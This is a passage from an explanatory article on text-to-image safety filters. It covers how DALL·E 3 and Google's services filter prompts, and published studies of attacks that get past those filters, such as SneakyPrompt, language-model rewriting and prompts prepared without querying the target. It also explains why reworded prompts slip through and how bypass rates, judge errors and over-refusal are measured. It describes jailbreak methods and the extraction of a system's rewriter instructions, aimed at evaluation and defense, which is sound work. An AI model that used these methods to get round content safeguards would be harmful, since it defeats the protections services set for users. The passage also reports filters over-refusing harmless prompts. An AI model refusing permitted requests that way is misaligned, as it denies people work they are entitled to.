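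A service that relied on POSI alone would still deliver a prohibited picture for about one in four attempts with prompts like these. *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (Jeon, Oh and colleagues, 2025) attributes the problem to the rewriter not seeing the resulting picture when it is in use. The rewriter can miss an unsafe prompt that sounds safe, and it can alter one that needed no change. The paper's rewriter receives the picture along with the prompt and either keeps the picture or revises the text and tries again. When both methods used only the first stage of training, 31 percent of its pictures were inappropriate after up to three rounds, compared with 38 percent for POSI. Each extra round generates another picture, which takes much more computation than running a text filter.

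### DALL·E 3 as its maker described it

DALL·E 3 launched in October 2023 with versions of all three designs. Its classifiers included OpenAI's Moderation API, which scores text for several kinds of harm, and ChatGPT served as a kind of guard model by refusing requests. To compile the word lists, OpenAI drew on its experience with DALL·E 2, its own search for risks and what early users had done.

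One test measured whether rewritten prompts described people in the varied way that OpenAI wanted. The system scored 64.0 when only ChatGPT's instructions were tuned for this purpose, 75.3 when GPT-4 did a second rewrite, and 77.1 when the second rewrite came from GPT-3.5, a smaller model that OpenAI had trained for the task. OpenAI launched with the 64.0 version, citing speed, performance and user experience. The test was about representation, not prohibited content, but any filter that adds another language model faces the same trade-off between better results and a longer wait.

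### DALL·E 3 as outsiders found it

The system card describes what OpenAI built, but not how the parts behaved in practice. Villa, Mirza and Pöpper (2025) inferred this from DALL·E 3's responses to test prompts in *Exposing the Guardrails*, a USENIX Security paper. They took 42 prompts from earlier research on getting past filters, translated them into 27 languages and combined each version with three different introductions, for a total of 3,402 prompts. DALL·E 3 accepted 1,750 and refused 1,652.

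Response times revealed much of the structure of DALL·E 2's filter. It refused 25 sensitive words and names within a quarter of a second each, about as fast as one would expect from a word list. It also refused altered spellings of the same words, but took longer. Villa and colleagues inferred that a second, slower check came after the list, possibly one that compared embeddings. DALL·E 3's fastest refusal took 1.07 seconds, compared with less than 0.14 seconds for DALL·E 2. The researchers suggest that DALL·E 3 either rewrote the prompt before filtering it or had a slower first filter.

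The researchers gave both systems the same 84 prompts, none of them in English, to see whether the newer system had inherited the older one's filter.

| | DALL·E 3 accepted | DALL·E 3 refused |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 accepted | 47 | 11 |
| DALL·E 2 refused | 8 | 18 |

The two systems refused nearly the same number of prompts, 26 and 29, but only 18 were refused by both. Some of the difference may be chance, because DALL·E 3 sometimes refused a prompt and later accepted the identical one, which the researchers attribute to the randomness of its language model. Chance is a harder explanation to accept for a second test, in which the researchers sent DALL·E 2 the 100 most harmful-sounding prompts that DALL·E 3 had written and successfully drawn. DALL·E 2 refused 23 of them, so DALL·E 3 had evidently not kept the old filter, at least not in the same form.

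Instead, it had a rewriter with written rules. Villa and colleagues got the system to reveal instructions in July 2024, though they caution that a language model can invent or omit parts of such a text. According to these instructions, ChatGPT had to translate every request into English. If a user named an artist who had worked after 1912, it had to replace the name with three adjectives, an art movement or era, and the artist's main medium. For a public figure, it had to describe someone of similar gender and build who didn't look like the person.

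Rewriting also softened prompts in ways that these rules didn't spell out. The researchers measured this with the Moderation API, which gives a text 11 scores, one for each kind of harm. They treated the scores as an arrow, $M_O$ for the original prompt and $M_R$ for the rewritten one, and compared the lengths:

$$\text{change} = \frac{\lVert M_R \rVert - \lVert M_O \rVert}{\lVert M_O \rVert} \times 100\%$$

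For the 33 English prompts that DALL·E 3 accepted, the median change in score was −84 percent. This shows that the language became much milder, but it doesn't show that the pictures did. In the paper's example, the request is for a starving, injured person, and the rewritten prompt still describes someone malnourished with visible fractures, in gentler words. The score fell by 98 percent, but the scene hardly changed. That would be fine under some policies, since the picture might belong in a charity appeal, but a company that wanted to prohibit the scene would have learned very little from the score.

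Villa and colleagues also found that the safeguards covered some languages and phrasings much less well than others. Their suggested remedies include translating prompts into a few well-covered languages before checking them, and using the same filters for all of a company's image generators.

### What Google documents

Google publishes more about how its text filters are organized than about how well they work. According to Google Cloud's documentation for Gemini, the company's family of AI models, the model may respond to an unsafe request with a text refusal, or a separate safety filter may block the prompt or the finished picture.

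Google's filter checks the prompt, the picture or both, depending on where a violation would show. It checks only the prompt for vulgar, toxic and dangerous content and for personal information, such as a credit card number. It checks only the picture for faces, when a customer's settings don't allow them. It checks both for violence, sexual content, hate and celebrities.

Imagen, another of Google's image generators, scores prompts rather than giving a plain yes or no. An example response in Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* rates a prompt in 12 categories, including weapons, politics and religion. Google doesn't filter on all of them. It calculates a health score, for instance, but doesn't block anything because of it, which should spare users the kind of trouble that Midjourney's ban on medical terms caused. Customers can also adjust how strictly the service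 filters sensitive pictures.

According to the guidelines, when Google's filter blocks a prompt, users see an error message that the prompt contains "sensitive words." Like Adobe's Firefly, Google doesn't name the words, but it does suggest rephrasing the prompt.

Google's recent model cards, which summarize a model's abilities and risks, give little information about the filters. The *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) and the *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (2026), both from Google DeepMind, list "safety filtering" among the safeguards and name the kinds of content that Google wants to prevent. The 2026 card rates the quality of the model's pictures in nine categories, with margins of error, but neither card reports how many prohibited prompts the filters miss or how many harmless ones they refuse. OpenAI's 2026 system cards do give figures for its safeguards.

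## How attackers moved from rewording to adversarial prompts

A text filter estimates from a prompt what a separate program, the generator, will draw. The two programs can respond very differently to the same change of wording, so a reworded prompt can pass the filter and still produce much the same image. In 2022 people found such wordings by hand, and researchers have since found more systematic ways to produce them.

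### Why a reworded prompt can pass

Companies train filters on prompts that staff have marked as allowed or prohibited, while developers train generators on pictures and captions. Neither process ensures that the two programs will interpret a wording the same way if it was absent from both sets of training data. The generator also learns which things usually appear together. Most photographs of people staying dry in a downpour contain an umbrella, so the generator may well draw one for a prompt that mentions only the rain and a dry coat.

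The umbrella service's classifier, which refuses every prompt that scores above 0.5, shows what can go wrong. The numbers are invented, and the first two scores are the same as before.

| Prompt | Classifier score | Chance of an umbrella in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| A woman holding a red umbrella | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| The man in the rain under a dome of black cloth | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| A commuter crossing the street in a downpour, one fist raised, her coat quite dry | 0.35 | 0.80 |
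| Something to keep the rain off | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Compared with the plain request for a red umbrella, the commuter prompt lowers the score by 0.53 but the chance of an umbrella by only 0.18. It passes and usually produces an umbrella. The last prompt also passes, but it lowers the chance of an umbrella by 0.88, more than it lowers the score, so the user will probably get a bus shelter. The prompt about the man in the rain lowers the score more than the chance, but the score doesn't fall below 0.5.

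A new wording works for the attacker when it brings the filter's score below the blocking threshold and reduces the chance of getting the prohibited picture by less than it reduces the score.

The comparison makes sense because an ideal classifier's score would be the chance of a violation. A score of 0.35 where the true chance is 0.80 is an ordinary estimation error. Every filter makes some of these errors, and a company that tests its filter on typical prompts may see very few, but attackers search for them. Suppose the filter badly misjudges one rewording in 50. A user who tries one rewording has a 2 percent chance of finding an error, while a user who tries 100 has an 87 percent chance of finding at least one ($1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$), assuming the errors are independent. Similar wordings probably share errors, which would lower the figure, but a filter that looks accurate on average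 can still be easy to get past.

*Mind the Gap* (2026), a test of attacks on several image generators, calls this mismatch the filter-generator discrepancy. A classifier that works on the generator's own embeddings removes one source of it, since both programs start from the same numbers. But the classifier is still trained on a limited set of labeled prompts, and it may give almost no weight to a feature that strongly affects the picture.

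A guard model can instead fail because it interprets a sentence better than the generator does. It gave the umbrella pine a score of 0.02, which is correct because the phrase means a tree, but a crude generator might still draw a pine with an umbrella under it. A filter that understands a prompt can therefore misjudge the picture, and making it better at English won't necessarily help.

Limited computing power also restricts what a filter can do. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) explains that outside filters have to be smaller and quicker than the model they protect, so the model can interpret things the filter can't. Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this for language models, showing that for some models, any prompt filter that runs much faster than the model will miss at least one harmful prompt.

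The magazine's "always" overstates the theorem, which shows that such models exist but not that every model is one. The researchers grant that the model they constructed may be contrived. Their result is also about language models, so it applies most naturally to image services that use a large language model to interpret requests. It gives little reason to think that a particular filter on an older diffusion model must fail, though the tests below show that many do.

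### Rewording by hand, then by program

The visual synonyms that OpenAI described in 2022 showed that DALL·E 2's filter depended too heavily on explicit language. Using them took no technical skill, and the idea spread quickly. The newsletter writer year2049 was still on the waiting list for the system when explaining the idea to readers in *DALL·E 2*.

Honest users also reworded prompts to get the images they wanted. *or, of assumptions, biases and filters* advises people who want a particular art style to phrase the request like the title of a real painting. In its example, a picture of the cartoon ninja Naruto in the style of the Georgian painter Niko Pirosmani came out closer to what the writer wanted after such a change. A service therefore can't treat a series of reworded prompts as proof of bad intent, because people also reword prompts while learning to use an image generator.

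In 2023, researchers at Johns Hopkins University used a program they called SneakyPrompt to search for wordings that got past the filters. It showed that the filters' mistakes were regular enough for a program to find. The OECD recorded SneakyPrompt that November in its monitor of AI incidents and hazards (*Researchers Bypass AI Image Generator Safeguards to Create NSFW Content*, 2023).

The news article *AI Art Generators Can Be Manipulated to Generate Inappropriate Content* reports that about 57 percent of test prompts got past the filter on DALL·E 2 and 96 percent on Stable Diffusion. The researchers estimated that prompts written by hand got past the Stable Diffusion filter about 33 percent of the time. The two Stable Diffusion figures are probably the most informative because they compare two ways of attacking the same model.

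Some of the early automated work tested the generator's reliability and did not involve filters. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research up to June 2024, separates attacks that aim at prohibited pictures from attacks that only try to make the generator draw the wrong thing. In one study of the second kind, adding five random characters to a prompt could change the picture significantly. The survey also found that most attacks of either kind used Stable Diffusion.

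### Language models on both sides

In December 2023, Yimo Deng and Huangxun Chen introduced an attack that used a language model to rewrite the prompt. The attack showed that filters could let through prompts they should have blocked when the wording was fluent and sounded harmless.

Filters also began to use language models, and by 2025 researchers reported that these had made one older kind of attack largely ineffective. Such attacks change a prompt's tokens, the words and pieces of words that a text encoder works with, and often leave nonsense in the text. *AutoPrompt* (2025) describes the resulting prompts as easily blocked.

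*JailbreakDiffBench* (Jin, Weng and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for this claim. It tested eleven filters on prompts that people had checked by hand and on 2,000 adversarial prompts from an earlier attack. Half of the adversarial prompts were the originals, and the other half were the same sort of prompt with non-dictionary words removed. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each of four filters caught. The plain prompts in the table are the benchmark's sexual ones, which most closely match the adversarial set.

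| Filter | Plain prompts | Adversarial prompts | Adversarial, non-words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 30.5 | 13.2 | 13.6 |
| DistilBERT classifier | 75.6 | 98.2 | 95.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.8 | 98.5 | 87.9 |
| GPT-4o | 92.5 | 99.1 | 87.5 |

The word list did worse on the adversarial prompts than on the plain ones, as the attackers intended, but the other ten filters did better. The non-words seem to have made the prompts easier to recognize, since GPT-4o caught fewer prompts once the non-words were gone.

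GPT-4o also refused 55 percent of harmless prompts, and a filter that refuses so much will catch most attacks whatever they look like. The DistilBERT classifier caught nearly as many attacks as GPT-4o and refused only 2 percent of harmless prompts. A more serious limit of the test is that the adversarial prompts came from an earlier attack and weren't adapted to these filters. The test shows that old token-level prompts fail against newer filters, but new ones designed for GPT-4o might do better.

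AutoPrompt was a response to that failure. It produced readable text that avoided words on banned lists, so filters that look for gibberish could not detect its prompts. It showed that strange wording is a poor sign of bad intent, because an attacker can make the same request in readable text.

Jin and colleagues also tested attacks against a complete system, in which GPT-4o-mini checked the prompt and a classifier checked the picture. They used 400 prompts and seven image generators. SneakyPrompt got 7 to 8 percent of its prompts past both checks, and nearly all of those produced a prohibited picture. Deng and Chen's rewriting got 54 to 59 percent past both checks, but most of the resulting pictures were harmless. The rewriting method's attack success rate, the share of test prompts that end in a prohibited picture reaching the user, was never above 8.25 percent. By that measure, the two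 methods were about equally effective.

The inequality from the umbrella example applies here. Rewriting a prompt greatly lowered the filter's score, but it usually lowered the chance of getting the prohibited picture just as much.

### What the 2026 attacks added

In April 2026, *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* reported success rates of up to 74 percent with prompts in ordinary language that take no technical knowledge to write. That was the best result, so a typical attempt would do worse. The filters still didn't account for what a plainly worded description would look like as a picture, a weakness OpenAI had described four years earlier.

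*Mind the Gap* followed in August with prompts that its researchers had prepared without sending anything to the target. They tested six systems, combining each of two text filters (a classifier and the guard model ShieldGemma) with three versions of Stable Diffusion. On average, 62 percent of the prompts got past the filter. Between 24 and 26 percent produced a prohibited picture when the researchers generated one image per prompt, and 29 to 33 percent produced at least one when they generated four. The two ends of each range come from different programs that judged the pictures.

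Different companies' filters tend to make the same mistakes, so an attacker can learn about one filter by studying another. An attacker who prepares prompts this way may be refused too few times to be noticed by a service that relies on warning or banning users after several refusals.

*Mind the Gap* also ran older attacks on the same systems, which allows a fairer comparison than rates from separate papers. The table gives percentages for ShieldGemma with Stable Diffusion 3.5 and for OpenAI's commercial model GPT-image-2. The success columns count a prompt as successful if the two judging programs classified at least one of its four pictures as prohibited.

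| Attack | ShieldGemma: passed | ShieldGemma: succeeded | GPT-image-2: passed | GPT-image-2: succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt (2023) | 33 | 5–6 | 82 | 11–33 |
| Language-model rewriting (late 2023) | 59 | 17 | 93 | 2–13 |
| Prompts prepared without querying the target (2026) | 49 | 23–25 | 93 | 27–40 |

The newest attack had the highest success rate on both systems, though its developers ran the comparison and had an incentive to tune their own method carefully. Of the two older attacks, rewriting did better against ShieldGemma and SneakyPrompt did better on GPT-image-2. A company therefore can't rely on a single ranking of attacks to judge the danger to its own service.

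The figures for GPT-image-2 are also rough. All of them are multiples of 1/45, which implies that the researchers used 45 prompts. With so few prompts, a rate of 27 percent has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. The two judging programs also gave different counts, with one finding 12 successes for the newest attack and the other 18.

Some of those successes may be pictures that OpenAI allows. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* system card describes classifiers that check text before generation and an analysis that checks the finished picture before the user sees it. If the same checks protected the version the researchers tested, every picture they counted had passed OpenAI's image check. In that case, either the check missed those pictures or the judging programs were stricter than OpenAI's policy.

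Rates from separate papers are even harder to compare. SneakyPrompt's 57 percent is the share of prompts that passed a filter in 2023, while the 29 to 33 percent from 2026 is the share that produced a prohibited picture, so the lower figures are not evidence that attacks have become less effective. *RISE* (2026), another test of attacks on image generators, found that judges from earlier papers often flagged harmless pictures, so some published success rates are probably too high.

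### Did semantic filters cause the escalation?

Word lists were easy to get around, so people reworded their prompts by hand. Companies then introduced semantic filters, which seems to be why attackers developed adversarial prompts. If so, better filters lead to better attacks, and a company should expect each improvement to be temporary.

The argument needs four premises:

1. Rewording by hand was enough to get past word lists.
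2. Semantic filters put a stop to it.
3. The people it had worked for then turned to automated attacks, rather than giving up or going elsewhere.
4. The automated attacks were aimed at semantic filters in particular.

Simple changes to a prompt could get it past a word list. The Intercept's reporters got past Midjourney's list with a variant spelling, and users got around its block on "arrest" by rewording. In the benchmark by Jin and colleagues, a word list missed about 70 percent of the plain sexual prompts, so many people wouldn't have needed to reword theirs.

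The second premise is much weaker, because rewording by hand never stopped working. OpenAI wrote in October 2023 that visual synonyms "point to a weakness of input classifiers", so it had found that rewording was a problem for classifiers as well as lists. Zhang and colleagues concluded in their 2024 survey that defenses were less successful when a prompt left out the prohibited words, and the 74 percent reported in April 2026 came from prompts in ordinary language.

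Semantic filters make some attacks harder. The 2026 attack in *Mind the Gap* got 75 percent of its prompts past the classifier but only 49 percent past ShieldGemma, a guard model. Both are semantic filters, so the difference shows only that a guard model is harder to pass than a classifier. A difference of that size would still give attackers a reason to improve their methods.

Researchers developed and published nearly all the automated attacks described here. They have reason to attack the strongest filter available, because getting past a weak one is hardly worth a paper. Someone who wants a prohibited picture has no such reason, and can download an image generator that has no filter. *Open Models, Open Risks* (Han, 2026) identified a set of openly available models that produce unsafe pictures. Some were released for that purpose, while others seemed harmless until someone tested them.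 For many people, downloading such a model must be easier than studying a company's filter, although journalists have also reported misuse of the commercial services.

Security researchers have had a similar argument about network intrusion detection, which uses trained models to spot break-ins. Many papers attack these models with gradients, which show what small change to an input would most alter a model's output. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites an earlier study by Apruzzese and colleagues that summed up the gap between research and practice as "Real attackers don't compute gradients." *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats their observation that no concrete evidence shows anyone using gradients to evade detection in a real intrusion, and argues that simple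 changes made without knowledge of the model are the more practical threat.

The parallel gives only limited support to the view that real attackers prefer simple methods, because outsiders can't easily send test inputs to a company's intrusion detector, whereas anyone with an account can send prompts to an image generator and see the results. Automated attacks are therefore more practical against image services than against networks. A lack of evidence for such attacks also doesn't show that they haven't happened, especially when only the companies can see the prompts.

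What researchers attacked contradicts the fourth premise. They apparently treated word lists and classifiers as parts of the same obstacle. SneakyPrompt's best-known commercial target was DALL·E 2, where Villa and colleagues later found signs of a fast word list followed by a slower check. Avoiding banned words was still one of AutoPrompt's aims in October 2025, more than two years after Midjourney had replaced word blocking with its AI moderator.

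The earliest automated work also fits the argument poorly. The studies that tried to make generators draw the wrong thing used a standard technique from older research on fooling trained models, and they would have been possible even if every service had kept its word list. Researchers were likely to try such methods on image generators once they could examine a popular one, Stable Diffusion.

Language models may also explain part of the timing. They made it practical both to build filters that analyze whole sentences and to rewrite prompts fluently, so the two would have appeared close together even if neither had caused the other.

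Semantic filters influenced the form of later attacks because they could recognize nonsense text that a word list would have ignored. AutoPrompt cites how easily such prompts are blocked as a reason for making its own readable. This is evidence about the design of some attacks, but it doesn't explain why people began attacking filters or why automated methods appeared when they did.

Midjourney could test whether semantic filters push users from rewording to adversarial prompts by checking its logs from the week in May 2023 when the AI moderator took over. If the filters do have this effect, the share of elaborate or machine-written prompts should have risen soon afterward, mainly among users whose rewordings had stopped working. If most of those users left or kept rewording by hand, the explanation would be wrong for the people the filter was meant to stop.

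Until a company releases counts of this kind, the argument that a better filter provokes more sophisticated attacks is a poor reason to hold one back. A service that kept only its word list would still face the attacks researchers have already published, and the list in Jin and colleagues' test caught about one in eight of those.

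## Measuring missed harm, false alarms and false successes

A company testing its filter needs two sets of prompts. Hostile prompts ask for prohibited pictures, either plainly or in wording meant to get past the filter. Honest prompts ask for pictures that the policy allows. With only the hostile set, a filter could get a perfect score by refusing everything, and with only the honest set, by refusing nothing. The company must also use the same settings for both sets. Otherwise it could report the low bypass rate of a strict setting alongside a lenient setting's low rate of refusing honest prompts.

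Someone should check the prompts' labels before the test starts. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined ten prompts that an earlier study of text chatbots had counted as violations of OpenAI's rules on political activities. For one prompt, an answer would clearly have broken the rules. Seven others were borderline, and two were clearly harmless. Under the earlier study's labels, a chatbot that answered all ten would have looked completely unsafe in that category.

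### Three rates from one test

Suppose the umbrella service sends 100 hostile prompts through its system and requests one picture for each. The numbers are invented.

| Stage | Prompts remaining |
|---|---|
| Sent | 100 |
| Passed the text filter | 40 |
| Still asked for an umbrella | 24 |
| Produced an umbrella | 12 |
| Picture also passed the image check | 8 |

The filter let through 40 of the 100 test prompts, so the bypass rate is 40 percent. Of those 40 prompts, 24 (60 percent) kept the meaning of the original request. The other 16 passed because the rewording had turned them into requests for something else, such as a bus shelter. Eight prompts led to a prohibited picture reaching the user, so the attack success rate is 8 percent.

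Each rate points to a different problem. If many prompts pass the filter but few keep their original meaning, the filter may be working correctly. If many pass with their meaning intact but few succeed, the service is relying on a weak generator or a good image check.

Preserved meaning is the hardest of the three to measure, because a comparison of texts can miss what the generator will add. The prompt about the commuter with the dry coat produces an umbrella four times in five without mentioning one, so a reviewer who compared it only with the original request might conclude that the meaning was lost. The measure helps explain why an attack failed, but reviewers have to check the pictures to tell whether it succeeded.

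The denominator matters as well. The eight successes are 8 percent of all the prompts, 20 percent of those that passed the text filter and 33 percent of those that also kept their meaning. A careless writer could call any of these the success rate. In OpenAI's tests of Images 2.0, the choice of denominator changes which mode looks safer. The checks missed 3.9 percent of the prohibited pictures in the ordinary mode and 12.5 percent in the thinking mode, but the missed pictures were 0.9 percent of all pictures in the ordinary mode and 0.8 percent in the thinking mode.

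When a service has several checks, it helps to count bypasses for each one separately. *CuRSE-Bench* (2026) did this for culture-specific prompts and a control set. On one version of Stable Diffusion 3.5, 98.9 percent of the culture-specific prompts passed the text filter, 95.0 percent passed the image filter and 94.4 percent passed both. For the control prompts, the figures were 92.1, 91.4 and 83.6 percent. Both filters were worse at stopping the culture-specific prompts, so fixing one would have closed only part of the gap between the two sets. Across five generators, an average of 96.3 percent of the culture-specific prompts passed both filters, though passing the filters does not show that a prompt produced a harmful image.

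### How extra attempts raise the success rate

If each attempt with a prompt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an extreme example. A prompt that works once in 100 attempts has a 98 percent chance of working at least once in 392. The number 392 comes from a published comparison of two attacks on a chatbot, which reported success rates of 89 percent for the new attack and 31 percent for the older one. The 89 percent came from generating 392 responses to each prompt and judging the most promising one, while the 31 percent came from judging a single response per prompt. Because the two percentages measured different things, the comparison couldn't show which attack was better.

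The average success rate for one attempt isn't enough to predict the rate for several. In the umbrella test, 8 of the 24 prompts that kept their meaning succeeded. If each of the 24 has a one-in-three chance on each attempt, about 19 will succeed at least once in four attempts, and the attack success rate will rise from 8 to about 19 percent. But if 8 always work and the other 16 never do, the rate stays at 8 percent regardless of the number of attempts.

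Chouldechova and colleagues found this pattern when they tested Meta's Llama 2 chatbots. Making the model's responses more random left the average success rate of a single attempt at about 20 percent, except at the most random settings. But the chance of at least one success in 49 attempts rose, because prompts that had almost never worked now had a small chance of working each time.

Repetition can also make an elaborate attack look better than it is. The same researchers sent 160 plain prompts to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, and 83 percent of them succeeded at least once. An earlier study tested 17 attacks on that model with about 50 attempts each, and the best scored 88 percent. The studies used different judges, so the five-point gap may mean little. A fair test of an attack on an image generator should likewise send the plain prompt as many times as the reworded one.

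Researchers can reasonably count successes by prompt, which shows what a persistent user could get, or by picture, which shows how much of the output is prohibited. A success rate is hard to interpret unless they report which they counted and how many pictures they requested per prompt.

### When the judge is wrong

A judge has to decide whether each picture breaks the policy. People are slow and expensive, so researchers usually rely on a program, and its mistakes change the result. Let $a$ be the true success rate, $r$ the judge's recall (the share of real violations that it flags) and $f$ its false-alarm rate (the share of harmless pictures that it flags). The success rate that researchers should expect to observe is

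$$r\,a + f\,(1 - a)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues show that a comparison of two systems can be unfair even when the judge is equally accurate on both. In their example, both systems have a true success rate of 50 percent, and the judge is right 80 percent of the time on each. On the first system, the judge has a recall of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 30 percent, so the observed success rate is 60 percent. On the second, its recall is 76 percent and its false-alarm rate is 16 percent, so the observed rate is 46 percent.

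*RISE*, a paper from the security company White Circle, measured such errors for image generators. People labeled about 1,300 generated pictures as no or weak violation, borderline, or explicit violation, and the researchers counted only explicit violations. They focused on nudity because all the services prohibit it and people agree about it more often than about the other categories tested.

The paper compares several automatic judges with these labels. NudeNet is an open-source nudity detector, and InternVL2 is a general model that accepts pictures and text. The third judge in the table is Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. White Circle gave it detailed criteria and a threshold calibrated against the human labels. The labeled set from DALL·E 3 contained 189 pictures, 53 of them violations, but the table scales the results to 100 violations. Precision is the share of flagged pictures that are real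 violations, and the number of flagged pictures in the table is 100 times recall divided by precision.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Flagged | Correctly | Wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 67% | 8% | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| InternVL2 | 35% | 79% | 226 | 79 | 147 |
| Calibrated Gemini | 67% | 70% | 104 | 70 | 34 |

NudeNet and the calibrated judge have the same precision, but NudeNet misses 92 of the 100 violations, while the calibrated judge misses 30. A company using NudeNet would think its service far safer than it is. InternVL2 finds the most violations, but about two-thirds of the pictures it flags are harmless, so using it to score attacks would count many failed attacks as successes.

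These percentages are based on small numbers of pictures. NudeNet's precision of 67 percent apparently comes from only six flagged pictures, four of which were violations. Its low recall is a more reliable finding, since it missed 49 of the 53 violations.

Precision also depends on how common violations are. They made up 28 percent of this set. If they made up 1 percent and each judge kept the same recall and false-alarm rate, InternVL2's precision would fall from 35 to about 1.4 percent, and the calibrated judge's from 67 to about 5 percent. The real drop would probably be smaller, because White Circle deliberately included many pictures that Gemini had scored high, which made the harmless pictures in the set harder to judge than ordinary ones. This choice may also have inflated Gemini's measured recall, since violations that it scored low were less likely to be included.

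Recall can also vary between services. NudeNet found 55 percent of the violations from Leonardo.ai, another commercial image generator, compared with 8 percent of those from DALL·E 3. If both services produced the same number of prohibited pictures, NudeNet would correctly flag about seven times as many from Leonardo.ai.

Human labels have limits too. White Circle measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that people would reach by chance:

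$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If people agree on 80 percent of pictures and would agree on 60 percent by chance, kappa is $0.2/0.4 = 0.5$. Kappa for nudity was 0.46 to 0.57, depending on the service, which counts as moderate agreement. For DALL·E 3 pictures in other categories, it ranged from 0.24 for hate to 0.38 for self-injury. When people disagree this much, some of a judge's apparent mistakes are disagreements about the correct label.

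The annotators were members of the research team and worked without detailed written instructions. Outsiders with a written policy might have judged some pictures differently, particularly borderline ones.

A more capable model isn't necessarily a better grader. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each left roughly two-fifths of 582 pictures unscored because of refusals or errors. Leaving those pictures out would bias the count if the model tended to refuse the most explicit ones. OpenAI's grader for Images 2.0 made ten judgments and took the consensus, which reduces random errors but can't correct an error the model makes every time.

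### Earlier attacks, counted again

White Circle also retested several published attacks. It first ran SneakyPrompt and two later methods, PGJ and MACPrompt, on open models. They succeeded 92 to 100 percent of the time, within a few percentage points of the published rates. On DALL·E 3, people confirmed no successes for any of the three.

The most likely reason for these zeros is that DALL·E 3 has stronger safeguards than the open models. Poor judges don't explain them, because the methods' own judges found no successes either. Some prompts may also have stopped working since the original studies, and the paper notes that companies often block known ones. The zeros don't prove perfect safety, because SneakyPrompt's collection has about 200 prompts, and no successes in 200 independent tests would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 1.5 percent.

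For other attacks, the measured success rate depended heavily on the judge. One attack, RPG-RT, had a reported success rate of 31 percent on DALL·E 3. In White Circle's run, NudeNet counted successes for 17 of 33 prompts, or 52 percent. The calibrated judge found three prohibited pictures in 990 attempts, or 0.3 percent.

That comparison exaggerates the drop because the first figure is based on prompts and the second on pictures. The three pictures came from one to three prompts, so the second figure would be between 3 and 9 percent of prompts, still far below 52 percent.

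The paper's version of another attack, FGPI, gives a cleaner comparison. It was tested on an open model with OpenAI's moderation added. The original judge counted successes for 55 of 75 prompts (73 percent), and the calibrated judge for 5 (6.7 percent). The calibrated judge counted 2.9 percent of the pictures as successes. White Circle had to rebuild the attack from its published description, so the original attack might do better.

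A third attack's measured success rate fell from 100 percent to zero when the calibrated judge replaced its own. All three attacks use automatic feedback to improve, so a weak judge is especially misleading. Training rewards whatever the judge counts as a success, including harmless pictures it flags by mistake.

White Circle also tested an attack of its own. This table gives its success rates for nudity, in percent, with three pictures per prompt.

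| Service | According to the calibrated judge | Confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 24.4 | 13.3 |
| Google's Nano Banana 2 | 15.8 | 9.5 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 5.1 | 3.3 |

Human review reduced the highest rate by almost half, even though the judge was much better than older judges. The confirmed rates may be slightly low if people reviewed only the pictures the judge flagged, because the judge misses some violations.

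The 13.3 percent isn't comparable to RPG-RT's 0.3 percent, because it is the share of prompts for which at least one of three pictures was prohibited. The share of pictures that were prohibited would be between 4.4 and 13.3 percent. Rates can also be higher for some services or kinds of content. The confirmed rate for nudity on Leonardo.ai was 40.1 percent.

For most other kinds of content, the researchers estimated the success rate by multiplying the judge's figure by its precision on a labeled sample. For graphic violence on Nano Banana 2, the judge counted successes for 54.9 percent of prompts with 38 percent precision, so the adjusted rate was 20.9 percent. The highest adjusted rate, for self-injury on the same service, was 47 percent. This adjustment removes false alarms on average but doesn't account for violations the judge missed.

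White Circle has a commercial interest in these results. White Circle's *Control AI Safety* advertises automated red-teaming and guardrails, and Fortune (2026) reported in May that the company had raised $11 million. Evidence that common tests are unreliable and that its own attack finds failures others miss could help the company sell those products. Its researchers also wrote the criteria, labeled the pictures and ran the competing attacks.

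The evidence against the older judges seems stronger than the evidence for the ranking of the attacks. The gap between NudeNet's recall of 8 percent and the calibrated judge's 70 percent is too wide for a few disputed labels to explain. The ranking depends more on how faithfully White Circle reproduced its competitors' methods, which the paper describes as "best effort" reproductions.

### What stricter safeguards cost honest users

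OpenAI's March 2025 tests of GPT-4o's image generation measured both missed violations and over-refusal. OpenAI used the red-teamers' prompts mentioned earlier and two other sets. The figures are percentages, and the number to the left of each arrow is the result before the chat model could refuse requests.

| Test prompts | Unsafe outcomes | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| From outside red-teamers | 4.5 → 2.9 | 5.9 → 14.4 |
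| Written automatically | 3.1 → 2.5 | 10.1 → 17.0 |
| Based on real-world scenarios | 7.1 → 6.8 | 0.4 → 0.7 |

On the red-teamers' prompts, the extra refusals prevented about a third of the unsafe outcomes but more than doubled wrong refusals. If both percentages refer to the whole set, there were 16 fewer unsafe outcomes and 85 more wrong refusals per 1,000 prompts. On the real-world prompts, there were three fewer unsafe outcomes and three more wrong refusals per 1,000.

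The same safeguard therefore seems to refuse too many harmless prompts on one set and a reasonable number on another. Red-teamers' prompts tend to lie close to the limits of the policy, where a cautious model is most likely to refuse something harmless. The real-world set better reflects what most users would experience, but it probably still contains more sensitive requests than ordinary traffic because OpenAI drew it from its safety categories. Oddly, the unsafe rate was highest on the real-world set, and the system card doesn't explain why.

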